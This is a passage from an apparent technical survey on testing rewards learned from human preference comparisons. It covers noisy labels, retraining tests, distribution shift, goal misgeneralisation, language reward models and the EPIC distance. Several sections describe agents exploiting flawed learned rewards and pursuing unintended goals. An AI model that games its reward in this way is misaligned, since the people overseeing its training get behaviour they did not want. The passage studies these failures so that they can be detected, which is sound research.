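The study also used four noisy teachers modelled on B-Pref's Stoc, Mistake, Skip and Myopic. Behaviour became much worse with all four, but test accuracy stayed high, and with Stoc and Skip it was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some networks with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than networks trained on less data with 98.5%, so choosing between them by validation accuracy would have selected the worse reward.

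Stoc mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, so even a low error rate can do damage. The result for Skip also differs from B-Pref, where Skip outperformed Oracle on the harder tasks. Skip may have done more harm in Tien and colleagues' experiment because the data are fixed, so skipping permanently removes comparisons between bad trajectories, whereas the learner in B-Pref keeps querying new behaviour as the agent improves.

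### Missing information

The true reward in Feeding depends partly on where the food ends up. When the reward network received this information, the agent succeeded 97% of the time. Without it, success fell to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food either. Its reward dropped whenever it spilled something, which taught it to hold the spoon steady. The policy and the reward network can therefore need different observations, so a benchmark should specify their inputs separately.

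(The 97% is also much higher than the 60% for Feeding in the main experiment, where the network had all the relevant information too. Some other setting must differ, perhaps the size of the network.)

Reward learning can fail even when the inputs contain all the necessary information. In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. Tien and colleagues gave the reward network everything it needed to work this out, removed the distractors, used perfect labels and tried larger networks and more data, but the agent still failed. Performance improved drastically only when they added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. Adding such an input makes the task much easier because the designer has already done part of the reward learning.

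### Testing factors together

Changing one factor at a time shows which factor caused a difference, but it can miss interactions between factors. Tien and colleagues found that noisy labels and distractors together caused a large loss of performance on Feeding. They also estimated how far the trained agent's behaviour strayed from the behaviour in the comparisons. Label noise raised this divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 with distractors present, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. An experimenter who tested noise only on inputs without distractors would have concluded that it was nearly harmless.

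Testing every combination of factors soon requires many runs. With four factors at two levels each and ten runs per setting, changing one factor at a time takes 50 runs (five settings), while a full design takes 160 (16 settings). A reasonable compromise is to change each factor alone, then combine the ones that reduced performance the most.

Results can also depend on the task. *SENIOR* (2025) combines a rule for selecting queries with a rule for exploration, and removes each in turn on six robot tasks. The selection rule contributed most to locking a door, and the exploration rule did well on pressing a handle. An ablation on either task alone would have been misleading.

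### Matching budgets, pairs and seeds

A comparison can be unfair even when every method gets the same number of labels. In *RENEW*, comparing more candidates at each training step uses up the 10,000 labels in fewer steps, so the learner makes 156 updates with two candidates and only 22 with eight. Eight candidates did worse, but the network also had far less training, so the result is weak evidence that the labels were less informative. The paper's comparison between active and random selection is cleaner because both use the same number of labels per step.

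If two methods don't choose their own queries, the designer can give them the same labelled pairs, so neither gets better data by chance. Active methods need different pairs, but they can draw from the same pool. Adikari and colleagues record exploratory behaviour once for each environment and give every preference-based method the same recordings, with the same number of queries at the same points in training. The drawback is that the teacher never sees the behaviour that appears later in training.

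Their scoring favours methods with more policies, though. For each teacher, they record the highest return in recent episodes from any of a method's policies. *LEMUR* has six policies, while some baselines have one. If the returns of six equally good policies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of six episodes will be about 13 points above average by luck alone. As the researchers point out, the fair comparison is with PbMORL, a baseline that also has six policies.

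Labelling rules need to match as well. *PB$^2$* (2025) says it follows B-Pref's Equal teacher, but it gives close pairs a random label where Equal records a tie. Its results therefore aren't directly comparable with Equal's, even on the same task.

Finally, the number of seeds limits how small a difference a benchmark can detect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for a method's average is about ±50 points with three runs, ±25 with five, ±14 with ten and ±9 with twenty. Three runs were enough for Tien and colleagues to show a gap between 10% and 83%, especially as the pattern recurred on other tasks, but were too few to rank query selection rules a few points apart. Publishing the score of every run requires no extra experiments and lets readers see whether an average reflects a consistent difference or a single failure.

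## Testing whether the learned reward generalises

An agent can perform well in its training environment even though its learned reward would fail elsewhere. A designer can check for this by testing the reward in situations increasingly different from those in the preference comparisons. The table starts with the least demanding test.

| Test | What is new | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
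| Unseen comparisons | Only the pairs | The reward ranks behaviour like that in the data |
| New agent, same world | The agent, which starts untrained | The reward alone is enough to teach the task in this world |
| New starts and layouts | Where things are | The reward doesn't depend on one arrangement |
| New dynamics | What actions do | The reward describes the goal, not the moves that used to reach it |
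| Separated cues | Features that used to coincide now come apart | The reward follows the right feature |

Passing one generalisation test is weak evidence that a learned reward will pass others. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five things that can change: the starting states, what the agent observes, how the system carries out the agent's actions, the dynamics and the reward. In published benchmarks and their own grid experiments, the ranking of methods depended on which of the five had changed.

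### The three-state example

An example with three states shows how a wrong reward can pass some of these tests. In the earlier example from Gleave and colleagues, the true order is A, B, C and the learned order is A, C, B. Suppose the true rewards are 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, while the learned rewards are 10 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C.

If the labels contain no errors and 98% of the comparisons include A, the learned reward predicts 98% of them correctly. A new agent trained on it goes to A and earns the best possible return, as does an agent trained on the true reward. If the designer then blocks the way to A, the agent with the learned reward goes to C and earns 0, although it could have earned 6 at B. Choosing between B and C at random would earn 3 on average, so the agent's normalised return is (0 − 3)/(6 − 3) = −1.

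Blocking B or C would have revealed nothing, because the agent would still have gone to A. A changed environment tests the learned reward only if the true and learned rewards could favour different behaviour in it.

### Unseen comparisons

The easiest test is to hold back some comparisons and check whether the learned reward predicts their labels. The designer should split the data by trajectory, not by pair. When each trajectory appears in many pairs, splitting the pairs at random puts the same trajectories in both the training and test sets, and a network can score well by memorising them.

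Even with a proper split, the test covers only behaviour that resembles the recordings. An agent trained on the reward may behave very differently from the recordings, which is how Tien and colleagues got poor policies from rewards with more than 90% test accuracy. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting robots to new settings, notes that a learned reward may assign arbitrary values to states its training data didn't cover.

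### A new agent in the same world

The retraining test scores a new agent that learned from the frozen final network alone, without the earlier networks that guided the original agent.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) focuses on this test. The experiment used HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, with a true reward that depends on forward speed and a penalty for effort. Over 50 rounds, a simulated teacher labelled 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, making errors according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

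The researchers varied how long the original agent trained during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million total steps, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. The agent therefore trained for 20,000 steps between rounds in the shortest runs and 160,000 in the longest. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times, then trained five new agents on each frozen reward.

Longer training produced better original agents but worse retrained ones. A benchmark that scored only the original agents would have favoured the 8-million-step rewards, which produced the worst retrained agents.

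McKinney and colleagues looked for the cause in the compared segments, which covered a wide range of true rewards in a run of 1 million steps but were concentrated among high rewards in a run of 8 million. They suggest that the network fitted the high-reward region too closely and gave poor guidance to an agent that couldn't run yet. The original agent had learned to run from earlier networks, when segments of clumsy behaviour were still arriving, so it didn't need the final network for that stage.

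The explanation is plausible, but a longer budget changes both the data and the sequence of rewards that the original agent learns from. A more direct test would be to add clumsy segments to the 8-million-step data and refit the reward. The original and retrained agents could also be scored under the frozen reward, much as Tien and colleagues did with theirs. This would help show whether the reward favours the wrong behaviour or is just hard to learn from scratch.

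Training five agents per reward helps to separate a bad reward from an unlucky training run. The sample still contains only ten rewards, though, so uncertainty about the effect of the budget should be estimated from the variation between them.

### Two rooms and five networks

In their other main experiment, McKinney and colleagues ruled out optimiser failure by calculating a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training a new agent by trial and error. The environment is a 20-by-20 grid, split into an inside half and an outside half by a wall with a two-cell gap. The agent earns rewards for staying inside, and the true rewards range from −1 to 10.

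They ran 20 seeds with a single reward network and 20 with an ensemble that averaged five networks. The original agents did about equally well in both cases. With a single network, some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the ensemble, every new policy did at least as well as its original agent.

The original agents had spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons contained little about the outside cells. A network's predictions there were largely arbitrary, and some were higher than any reward inside. A new policy then headed for an outside cell that was worth nothing.

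A rough calculation shows how averaging helps. Suppose a network correctly learns that the best inside cells are worth 10, but its predictions for about 200 outside cells vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of 200 such predictions is typically about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, or 11, which is more than the 10 predicted for the best inside cells. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, to 1.8, and lowers the highest outside prediction to about 5.

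Averaging an ensemble of reward networks works only if the networks make different mistakes. When a misleading cue appears throughout the data, as joint speed did in Tien and colleagues' arm task, every network can learn it, and the averaged reward will then depend on it too.

### How far the retraining result extends

The effect of the training budget didn't appear in a simpler 10-by-10 grid, where the agent started in one corner and earned a reward of 10 for reaching another. With more training steps, both the original and the new policies improved and then levelled off. McKinney and colleagues suspect that performance doesn't decline gradually in such a small world because the original agent either finds the best policy in every round or explores too little and fails completely. However, the learned reward did get worse after 400,000 steps according to EPIC, a measure of the distance between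 two rewards.

The researchers acknowledge that their worlds and true rewards are simple, and that HalfCheetah's reward is essentially a weighted sum of the network's inputs. Others had seen retrained agents fail in Atari games, but the researchers say the cause there may be different. They also say that using ensembles and training the original agent for less time may not help at a larger scale.

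Retraining doesn't always hurt performance. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) ran the same test on simulated walking robots, with error-free labels. Depending on the number of labels, new agents trained on PEBBLE's frozen rewards did worse than the original agents, matched them or beat them. The paper's own method also trains the reward network to represent how the environment responds to actions. New agents trained on its frozen rewards generally matched or beat agents trained jointly with the reward, and in one comparison, with more than 200 labels, they learned faster than agents trained on the true reward.

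The retraining test matters if the learned reward will be used again, for example with a stronger training algorithm or a different kind of agent. Someone who only wants a policy for the training environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that, in that case, a method whose rewards fail the test should count as learning a policy rather than a reward.

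### New starts and layouts

If an agent is retrained in the same environment, a reward that has only learned where objects are can still pass the test. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) shows how to test for this systematically. Its suite was built for learning from demonstrations, but the design would also work with comparisons.

A robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace containing coloured blocks and goal regions. There are eight tasks, such as pushing a block into a corner, lining up all the blocks or sorting them by colour. All demonstrations of a task come from one fixed arrangement. The tests then change one aspect at a time:

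- **Jitter** moves the robot and objects slightly, by up to 5% of the possible range.
- **Layout** places everything at random.
- **Colour** and **Shape** change those properties of the blocks.
- **CountPlus** changes the number of blocks, along with their shapes, colours and positions.
- **Dynamics** slightly changes the friction and the strength of the robot's motors.

A final variant combines all the changes that suit the task. Episodes of a task have the same fixed length in every variant, so their endings don't reveal the goal.

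The table shows average scores after ten demonstrations per task, with five seeds for each. A robot that does nothing scores 0 and a perfect demonstrator scores 1. Some variants don't apply to every task, so the averages cover slightly different sets of tasks.

| Method | Original arrangement | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
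| Generative adversarial imitation | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Adversarial imitation did better in the original arrangement but worse when the colours changed, so a single overall score would have hidden a difference between the methods. The cause of the low scores on Layout was visible in one task, where the robot drove forward in much the same arc wherever it started.

These numbers measure how well the policy generalises, not the reward, because Toyer and colleagues took the policy learned in the original arrangement and ran it in the new one. A reward can generalise even if the policy trained on it doesn't, because a new agent can use the reward to learn the new layout. To test a learned reward with MAGICAL, the designer would have to freeze it and train a new agent in each variant.

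*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) takes rewards learned from comparisons and evaluates them in environments that the learner hasn't seen. Its method also creates new environments to ask the teacher about during learning, so that the comparisons cover the teacher's preferences in varied settings. It performed better in the unseen environments than earlier query methods.

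### New dynamics

A learned reward can work well in one environment and be useless after a small change to it. In the earlier task, where the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, an algorithm that receives regret-based labels may learn advantages instead of this reward. The advantages are 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, and they work well as rewards in the original environment.

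A wall now blocks the route, and the way round it begins with one step to the side. Before the wall was added, this step led away from the goal, so its learned score is −2. Moving straight ahead still scores 0, even though the agent now only bumps into the wall. The best policy under the learned scores is therefore to push against the wall forever. An agent trained on the true reward, which is still −1 per step, would go round.

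A new wall changes the result of an action, so it changes the dynamics as well as the layout. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which infers rewards from expert behaviour, adds both walls and "sticky" cells to its test grid. In a sticky cell, any action has a 0.8 probability of leaving the agent in place, so leaving takes five attempts on average. With a penalty of 1 per step, crossing three sticky cells incurs a total penalty of about 15 instead of 3, and a detour of ten extra steps becomes worthwhile. A transfer test needs this kind of change, in which the goal stays the same but the best route differs. The inferred rewards still led to optimal or near-optimal behaviour in the test grid.

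More data doesn't always fix failures of this kind. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the error in a new world has two parts. One shrinks as the learner sees more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that didn't affect the expert's behaviour in any training world, so no number of demonstrations from those worlds can remove it.

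In the paper's experiments, the researchers learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in small random worlds and tested them in 1,000 worlds with unseen dynamics. The largest loss of value was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one world, and 0.03 when the same number came from ten very different worlds in turn. Comparisons carry different information from demonstrations, but in a preference benchmark too, the number of different worlds in the data can matter more than the number of labels.

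### Cues that come apart

The hardest tests remove a coincidental correlation that was present in the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a set of six grid tasks built for this purpose.

In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks to the goal and stops there ends with still water, so the learned reward may be for still water rather than for reaching the goal. The test worlds are the same as the training worlds, because the agent can get still water without reaching the goal by stopping somewhere else.

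In the other three, the coincidence holds in 90% of the training environments. The goal is usually in one place, the right door is usually in the upper wall, or the key is usually yellow and the other object isn't. In the test environments, goals, doors and colours vary freely.

Chen and colleagues learned a reward from recorded behaviour and then trained a new agent on it, so this is also a retraining test. The table shows average true returns over five seeds for ordinary preference learning and for their method, IMPEC, which chooses informative recordings and sorts them into a single ranking. Placing one recording in the ranking produces a preference label between it and each of the others.

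| Task | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Empty room (water) | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Moving obstacles (water) | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Lava (water) | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava (goal position) | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Fetch a key (colour) | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Go to a door (position) | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

The large spreads matter more than the averages. According to Chen and colleagues, the methods differed mainly in how many of the five seeds learned the spurious goal. An average of 8.7 on the lava task therefore doesn't describe a typical run. For tests of this kind, a benchmark should report the share of runs that pursue the wrong cue. The researchers call the statistical evidence for IMPEC's advantage "not particularly strong".

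All methods did poorly on the door task. The main table has no row for an agent trained on the true reward, so the low scores could come from confused rewards or from a task that is hard to learn with any reward.

### A wrong reward or a wrong goal?

An agent can pursue the wrong goal in a new environment even if it was trained on the correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the true reward, without comparisons, to train a simulated mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they later placed it at random, the mouse still navigated skilfully to that corner instead of to the cheese. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue a different goal.

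In a preference benchmark with the same maze, the designer could easily mistake the agent's failure for a fault in the learned reward. To separate the two, the designer can train four agents, one for each combination of reward (true or learned) and training mazes (familiar or changed), and then score all four in changed mazes under the true reward.

| Reward | Mazes where the agent trains | Likely cause if the agent misses the cheese |
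|---|---|---|
| True | Familiar | Goal misgeneralisation, since the reward was correct |
| True | Changed | The task is too hard or the training too short |
| Learned | Familiar | The reward, the agent's generalisation or both |
| Learned | Changed | The learned reward, if the agent with the true reward succeeded in these mazes |

Comparing an agent trained on the learned reward in changed mazes with one trained on the true reward in the same mazes tests whether the learned reward generalises. Many studies train an agent only on the learned reward in the original mazes, and that result alone can't separate the causes of poor performance.

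That version is more informative if the designer also scores the agent under the learned reward. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that exploits a wrong reward earns a lot of it, while an agent that misgeneralises earns little of the reward it was supposed to maximise. If the mouse goes to an empty corner, for example, a high learned reward for doing so means that the reward is wrong, and a low one means that the mouse has misgeneralised.

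An agent can also fail in a changed maze by getting stuck, which isn't goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by testing whether pursuit of some goal explains the agent's path better than a fixed habit does. They measured fit as a negative log probability, so a lower score means a better fit. In a small grid, an agent that went to the old goal position scored 14.1 for the goal and 30 for the habit, while an agent that got lost scored 72 and 69. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires a low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify how low. An agent trained on the true reward in the changed maze provides a standard for comparison.

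### How many changed mazes does the agent need?

A few unusual training levels can prevent goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

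Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share more widely in grid mazes. They too trained agents on the true reward, so their results concern the agent's generalisation, not reward learning. With ordinary training, the mouse reliably learned to seek the cheese once the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of mazes. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, having it off the dish in about 1% of mazes was enough.

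Part of the reason is that rare failures barely lower the average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, always going to the corner lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may never correct this behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried methods that keep choosing mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all of these methods worked when 1% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere.

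The researchers assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual mazes. But a learned reward may be wrong in exactly those mazes, so their remedy can't replace a test of the reward. A benchmark should train the new agents mainly or entirely in changed mazes, because if only 1% of the mazes are changed, even an agent with a perfect learned reward may go to the corner.

### Conditions for a valid test

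A low score in a changed world is evidence against the learned reward only if four things hold:

1. The true reward still applies.
2. An agent trained on the true reward succeeds.
3. An agent trained on a trivial reward fails.
4. The comparisons could have settled the right answer.

The true reward no longer applies when the new environment contains something it doesn't cover. If a designer adds puddles to the delivery grid without setting a reward or penalty for driving through them, there is no right answer about whether the agent should do so. Setting one after collecting the comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because the teacher's labels couldn't have reflected it. New positions, walls and dynamics are safer changes because the existing reward still covers every event.

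The agent trained on the true reward shows how much success is possible. Some of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' test mazes have no solution, so even a perfect agent can't collect all the cheese. Their practical ceiling was the performance of agents trained only on mazes with the cheese away from the corner. On a small grid, exact planning would give the ceiling directly.

The trivial-reward control has to be repeated in the changed world, since new layouts can make a task easier by accident. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it just by running through the level, which gives the score that comes from luck alone.

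Designers can most easily overlook the condition that the comparisons must contain enough information to distinguish the intended reward from the alternatives. Let w be the learned reward for touching the cheese and v the learned reward for being in the corner. If the cheese is always in the corner, every segment contains both events or neither, so comparing a successful segment with an unsuccessful one reveals only w + v. If the labels show that this sum is 4, then w = 4 with v = 0 and w = 0 with v = 4 both fit perfectly. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, a mouse maximising the first reward would go to the cheese, while one maximising the second would go to the corner.

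As with the cubes whose size and colour always matched, more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help. But if some segments show a mouse in an empty corner, comparing them with segments of aimless wandering reveals v. Confusing Minigrid provides such evidence in its goal-position, door and key tasks, because the coincidence doesn't hold in 10% of the training environments. If the two recordings in a pair come from independently drawn environments, 19% of pairs (1 − 0.9²) include at least one unusual environment, though not all of those pairs will be informative.

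A designer can check this condition before training anything. In a small world, the designer can search for a second reward that fits all the comparisons equally well but leads to different behaviour in the test world. If one exists, the comparisons are not enough to identify the right reward.

### Is a default guess worth measuring?

When the comparisons don't determine the answer, the test measures the learner's default guess. These guesses can be surprisingly orderly. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. The researchers wrote the reward themselves, so this study is also about agents, not learned rewards. They tested each agent with all 276 pairs from 24 objects, many of which it had never seen.

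Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects. But when the researchers gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating, the scores correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually affected these choices more than colour did. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some attraction to features of the first.

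This regularity is a good reason to measure default guesses. Real data will always leave some cases ambiguous, and people who use a learned reward need to know how it is likely to score them. If a learner tends to follow shape, a designer can collect comparisons in which shape is misleading. Toyer and colleagues also treat some guesses as reasonable. They chose demonstrations from which a human observer could infer the goal well enough to solve the test variants, and tried to rule out obvious misunderstandings. They point out that even 14-month-old infants can imitate an action with an object of a different colour or shape.

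The argument against such tests is that the score may depend more on the designer's choice of answer than on the quality of the learner. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape. The training data fit both "yellow things" and "lines" as the goal, so the agent generalised well if the designer intended the first and badly if the designer intended the second. The preference for colour is the opposite of the usual pattern in the study with 276 pairs, so a preference found with one network and set of objects may not hold for another.

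A default can even depend on the units of the inputs. In the cheese example, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two inputs, both equal to 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese in the corner. If the weights are fitted by gradient descent from zero, both inputs contribute equally to the reward. If the program codes the corner as 2 instead of 1, the corner's weight grows twice as fast and then multiplies an input twice as large, so the corner contributes four times as much as the cheese and the mouse will go to the corner. Coding the cheese as 2 instead would send the mouse to the cheese, even though the comparisons are the same.

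Default guesses are therefore worth measuring, but they shouldn't count towards a score for how well a method learns from preferences. For each pair of features that coincide in training, such as colour and shape, a fair design would include one task where colour is the true goal and another where shape is. A method that always favours the same feature can't pass both. To measure learning, the designer can then add comparisons that separate the features and record how many each method needs to get both tasks right.

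### Reward models for language

Similar failures occur in language models, though few tests there can be as controlled as a maze. Reward models for language usually learn from comparisons of responses written by an early version of the model. As training continues, the model's responses become less like those in the comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the reward then keeps rising while the quality people see in the responses stagnates or falls.

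They prove that even unlimited comparisons of the early responses may not prevent this if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, because the best fit to the early responses needn't be the best fit to later ones. Their remedy gives more weight to comparisons of responses that the current model is likely to write. It improved the final model on summarisation and chatbot tasks without any new labels, which supports their explanation. HalfCheetah had the opposite gap in coverage, with too little clumsy early behaviour in the comparisons. Language models mostly avoid that problem because they start from a trained model instead of from scratch.

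The closest equivalent of the new-agent test is to train different language models with the same reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that results can get significantly worse when the reward model and the model being trained come from different model families. The reward model with the highest benchmark score may therefore be a poor choice for a particular model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, but that models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Accuracy predicted results better when the reward model was only used to pick the best of several responses than when it was used for training, which can move the language model further from its original responses.

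Reward models also show weaknesses on new comparisons. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, which mostly uses new prompts written by people, than on the original RewardBench. But in RewardBench 2 models must pick the best of four responses instead of two, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%, so poor generalisation may not explain the whole drop.

Misleading cues are a problem here too. *RM-Distiller* (2026) reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model did very badly on a test of common judging biases because it relied on superficial patterns. *R-Align* (2026) found that reward models that write out their reasons often chose the right response for the wrong reason. More capable models did this less often, but their accuracy on the labels alone was almost the same as that of weaker models.

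None of these tests has a true reward for human preferences. Ackermann and colleagues describe a common substitute, in which a large reward model labels responses in place of a human judge and a smaller one learns from those labels. Researchers can then use the large model to score every new response, as in a grid. If the small model passes, its scores match the large model's in the new situation, but people may still disagree with both.

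## Measuring the distance between learned and true reward

In a benchmark, the true reward and the learned reward are both programs that turn a move into a number, so a designer can compare their outputs without training an agent. This saves time and keeps optimiser failure from affecting the result. The comparison can also include moves that no sensible agent makes now but that could matter once someone adds a wall or blocks a goal.

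### Differences that don't matter

The obvious method is to average the absolute difference between the two rewards. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this average can be large for rewards that lead to the same behavior and small for rewards that lead to very different behavior. If we multiply every reward on the delivery grid by 10, the reward at the destination rises from 50 to 500, a difference of 450, but the best route stays the same. If we instead divide every reward by 1,000 and compare the result with a copy whose signs are reversed, the two never differ by more than 0.1. Yet a van maximizing the first drives to the destination, while a van maximizing the second drives into a sheep.

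Multiplying by a positive number is one harmless change. Another is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ with action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal and let γ be 1. A step towards the goal then earns 0 and a step away earns −2. Along a route, each potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the first and last remain. From five steps away, every route to the goal gains exactly 5. The direct route rises from −5 to 0 and a seven-step route from −7 to −2, and their order stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the optimal policies, whatever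 the moves do and wherever the agent starts.

The shaped rewards of 0 and −2 equal the advantages that a learner can infer from regret-based labels. Those advantages failed when a wall blocked the route because the learner had stored them only by state and action. A reward that also depends on the next state would give −1 for bumping into the wall, since the agent stays in place and the two potentials cancel. The agent would then go around the wall.

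### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to ignore positive scaling and potential shaping. It first converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for all shaped versions of a reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capitals S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn independently at random, and E is the average over these draws. The formula adds the average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts the overall average, with discounting. Suppose shaping raises the potential of s by 5. This lowers the reward for the move by 5 and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel.

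Next, the designer draws moves from a coverage distribution, which says how often each combination of state, action and next state should appear in the comparison. The final step is to calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over these moves, and convert it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and opposite rewards 1.

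In the three-state example, suppose the true rewards for entering A, B and C are (2, 1, 0) and the learned rewards are (2, 0, 1). All states and moves are equally common in the coverage distribution. The reward depends only on the state the agent enters, so the canonical form subtracts the mean, which is 1. This leaves (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). The products of matching entries sum to 1, and the squares in each list sum to 2, so the correlation is 1/2. The distance is √(0.5/2) = 0.5, although both rewards lead to the same behaviour while A is reachable.

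Gleave and colleagues give a similar example in a three-by-three grid. Two of their reward functions favour the same route if every move succeeds, but different routes if the agent sometimes slips towards a cliff. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the EPIC distance unchanged, even though it can change the best behaviour in tasks that end. To detect such a constant, the designer has to model the end of the task as a state where the agent stays and receives zero reward, and include transitions from that state to itself in the coverage distribution.

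### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward. In a world with finitely many states and actions,

loss ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ).

The loss is how much less true return the agent gets than an optimal agent would, and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward. K measures coverage. It must be large enough that, for every move and time step, K times the move's probability in the coverage distribution is at least its probability under each of the two optimal policies. If one of those policies makes a move that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply. The bound also holds in worlds where the same actions have different effects, if the coverage condition holds there too.

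The guarantee is loose. In the three-state example, suppose the agent can go from any state to any other or stay put, which makes nine moves, and γ is 0.9. K is 9 and the root-mean-square reward is 1.29, so the bound is 16 × 9 × 1.29 × 0.5 / 0.1, or about 930. But rewards here lie between 0 and 2, so no agent can lose more than 20, and the bound is informative only at distances below about 0.01. The bound does ensure that the loss shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it doesn't give a practical pass mark.

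A large distance doesn't guarantee a lower return either. In an environment where actions have no effect, every policy earns the same return, however wrong the learned reward is.

### Learned rewards in two mazes

To test whether the distance predicts performance, Gleave and colleagues used a simulated maze in which a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards there with several methods, using labels or demonstrations generated from the true reward. They then trained new agents on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, where a policy from the original maze runs into the wall.

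They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the measure give a misleading result. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table shows distances from the true reward under different coverage distributions, and average true returns over nine seeds.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
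|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance correctly separated the good learned rewards from the bad ones, even for the changed maze, without using any data from that maze. It also detected a failure that testing only the original agents would have missed. The policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as much as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the same adversarial rewards failed. The test was fairly easy, though, because it included only two good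 rewards and two bad ones.

The Mirage reward shows how much the measured distance depends on which states the data covers. Neither the random policy nor the expert went near the misleading spot often enough to affect the measurement, so Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any learned reward did. A mixture of the two policies covered the spot because the expert moves got around the wall and the random moves then strayed from the goal.

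### Comparing returns instead

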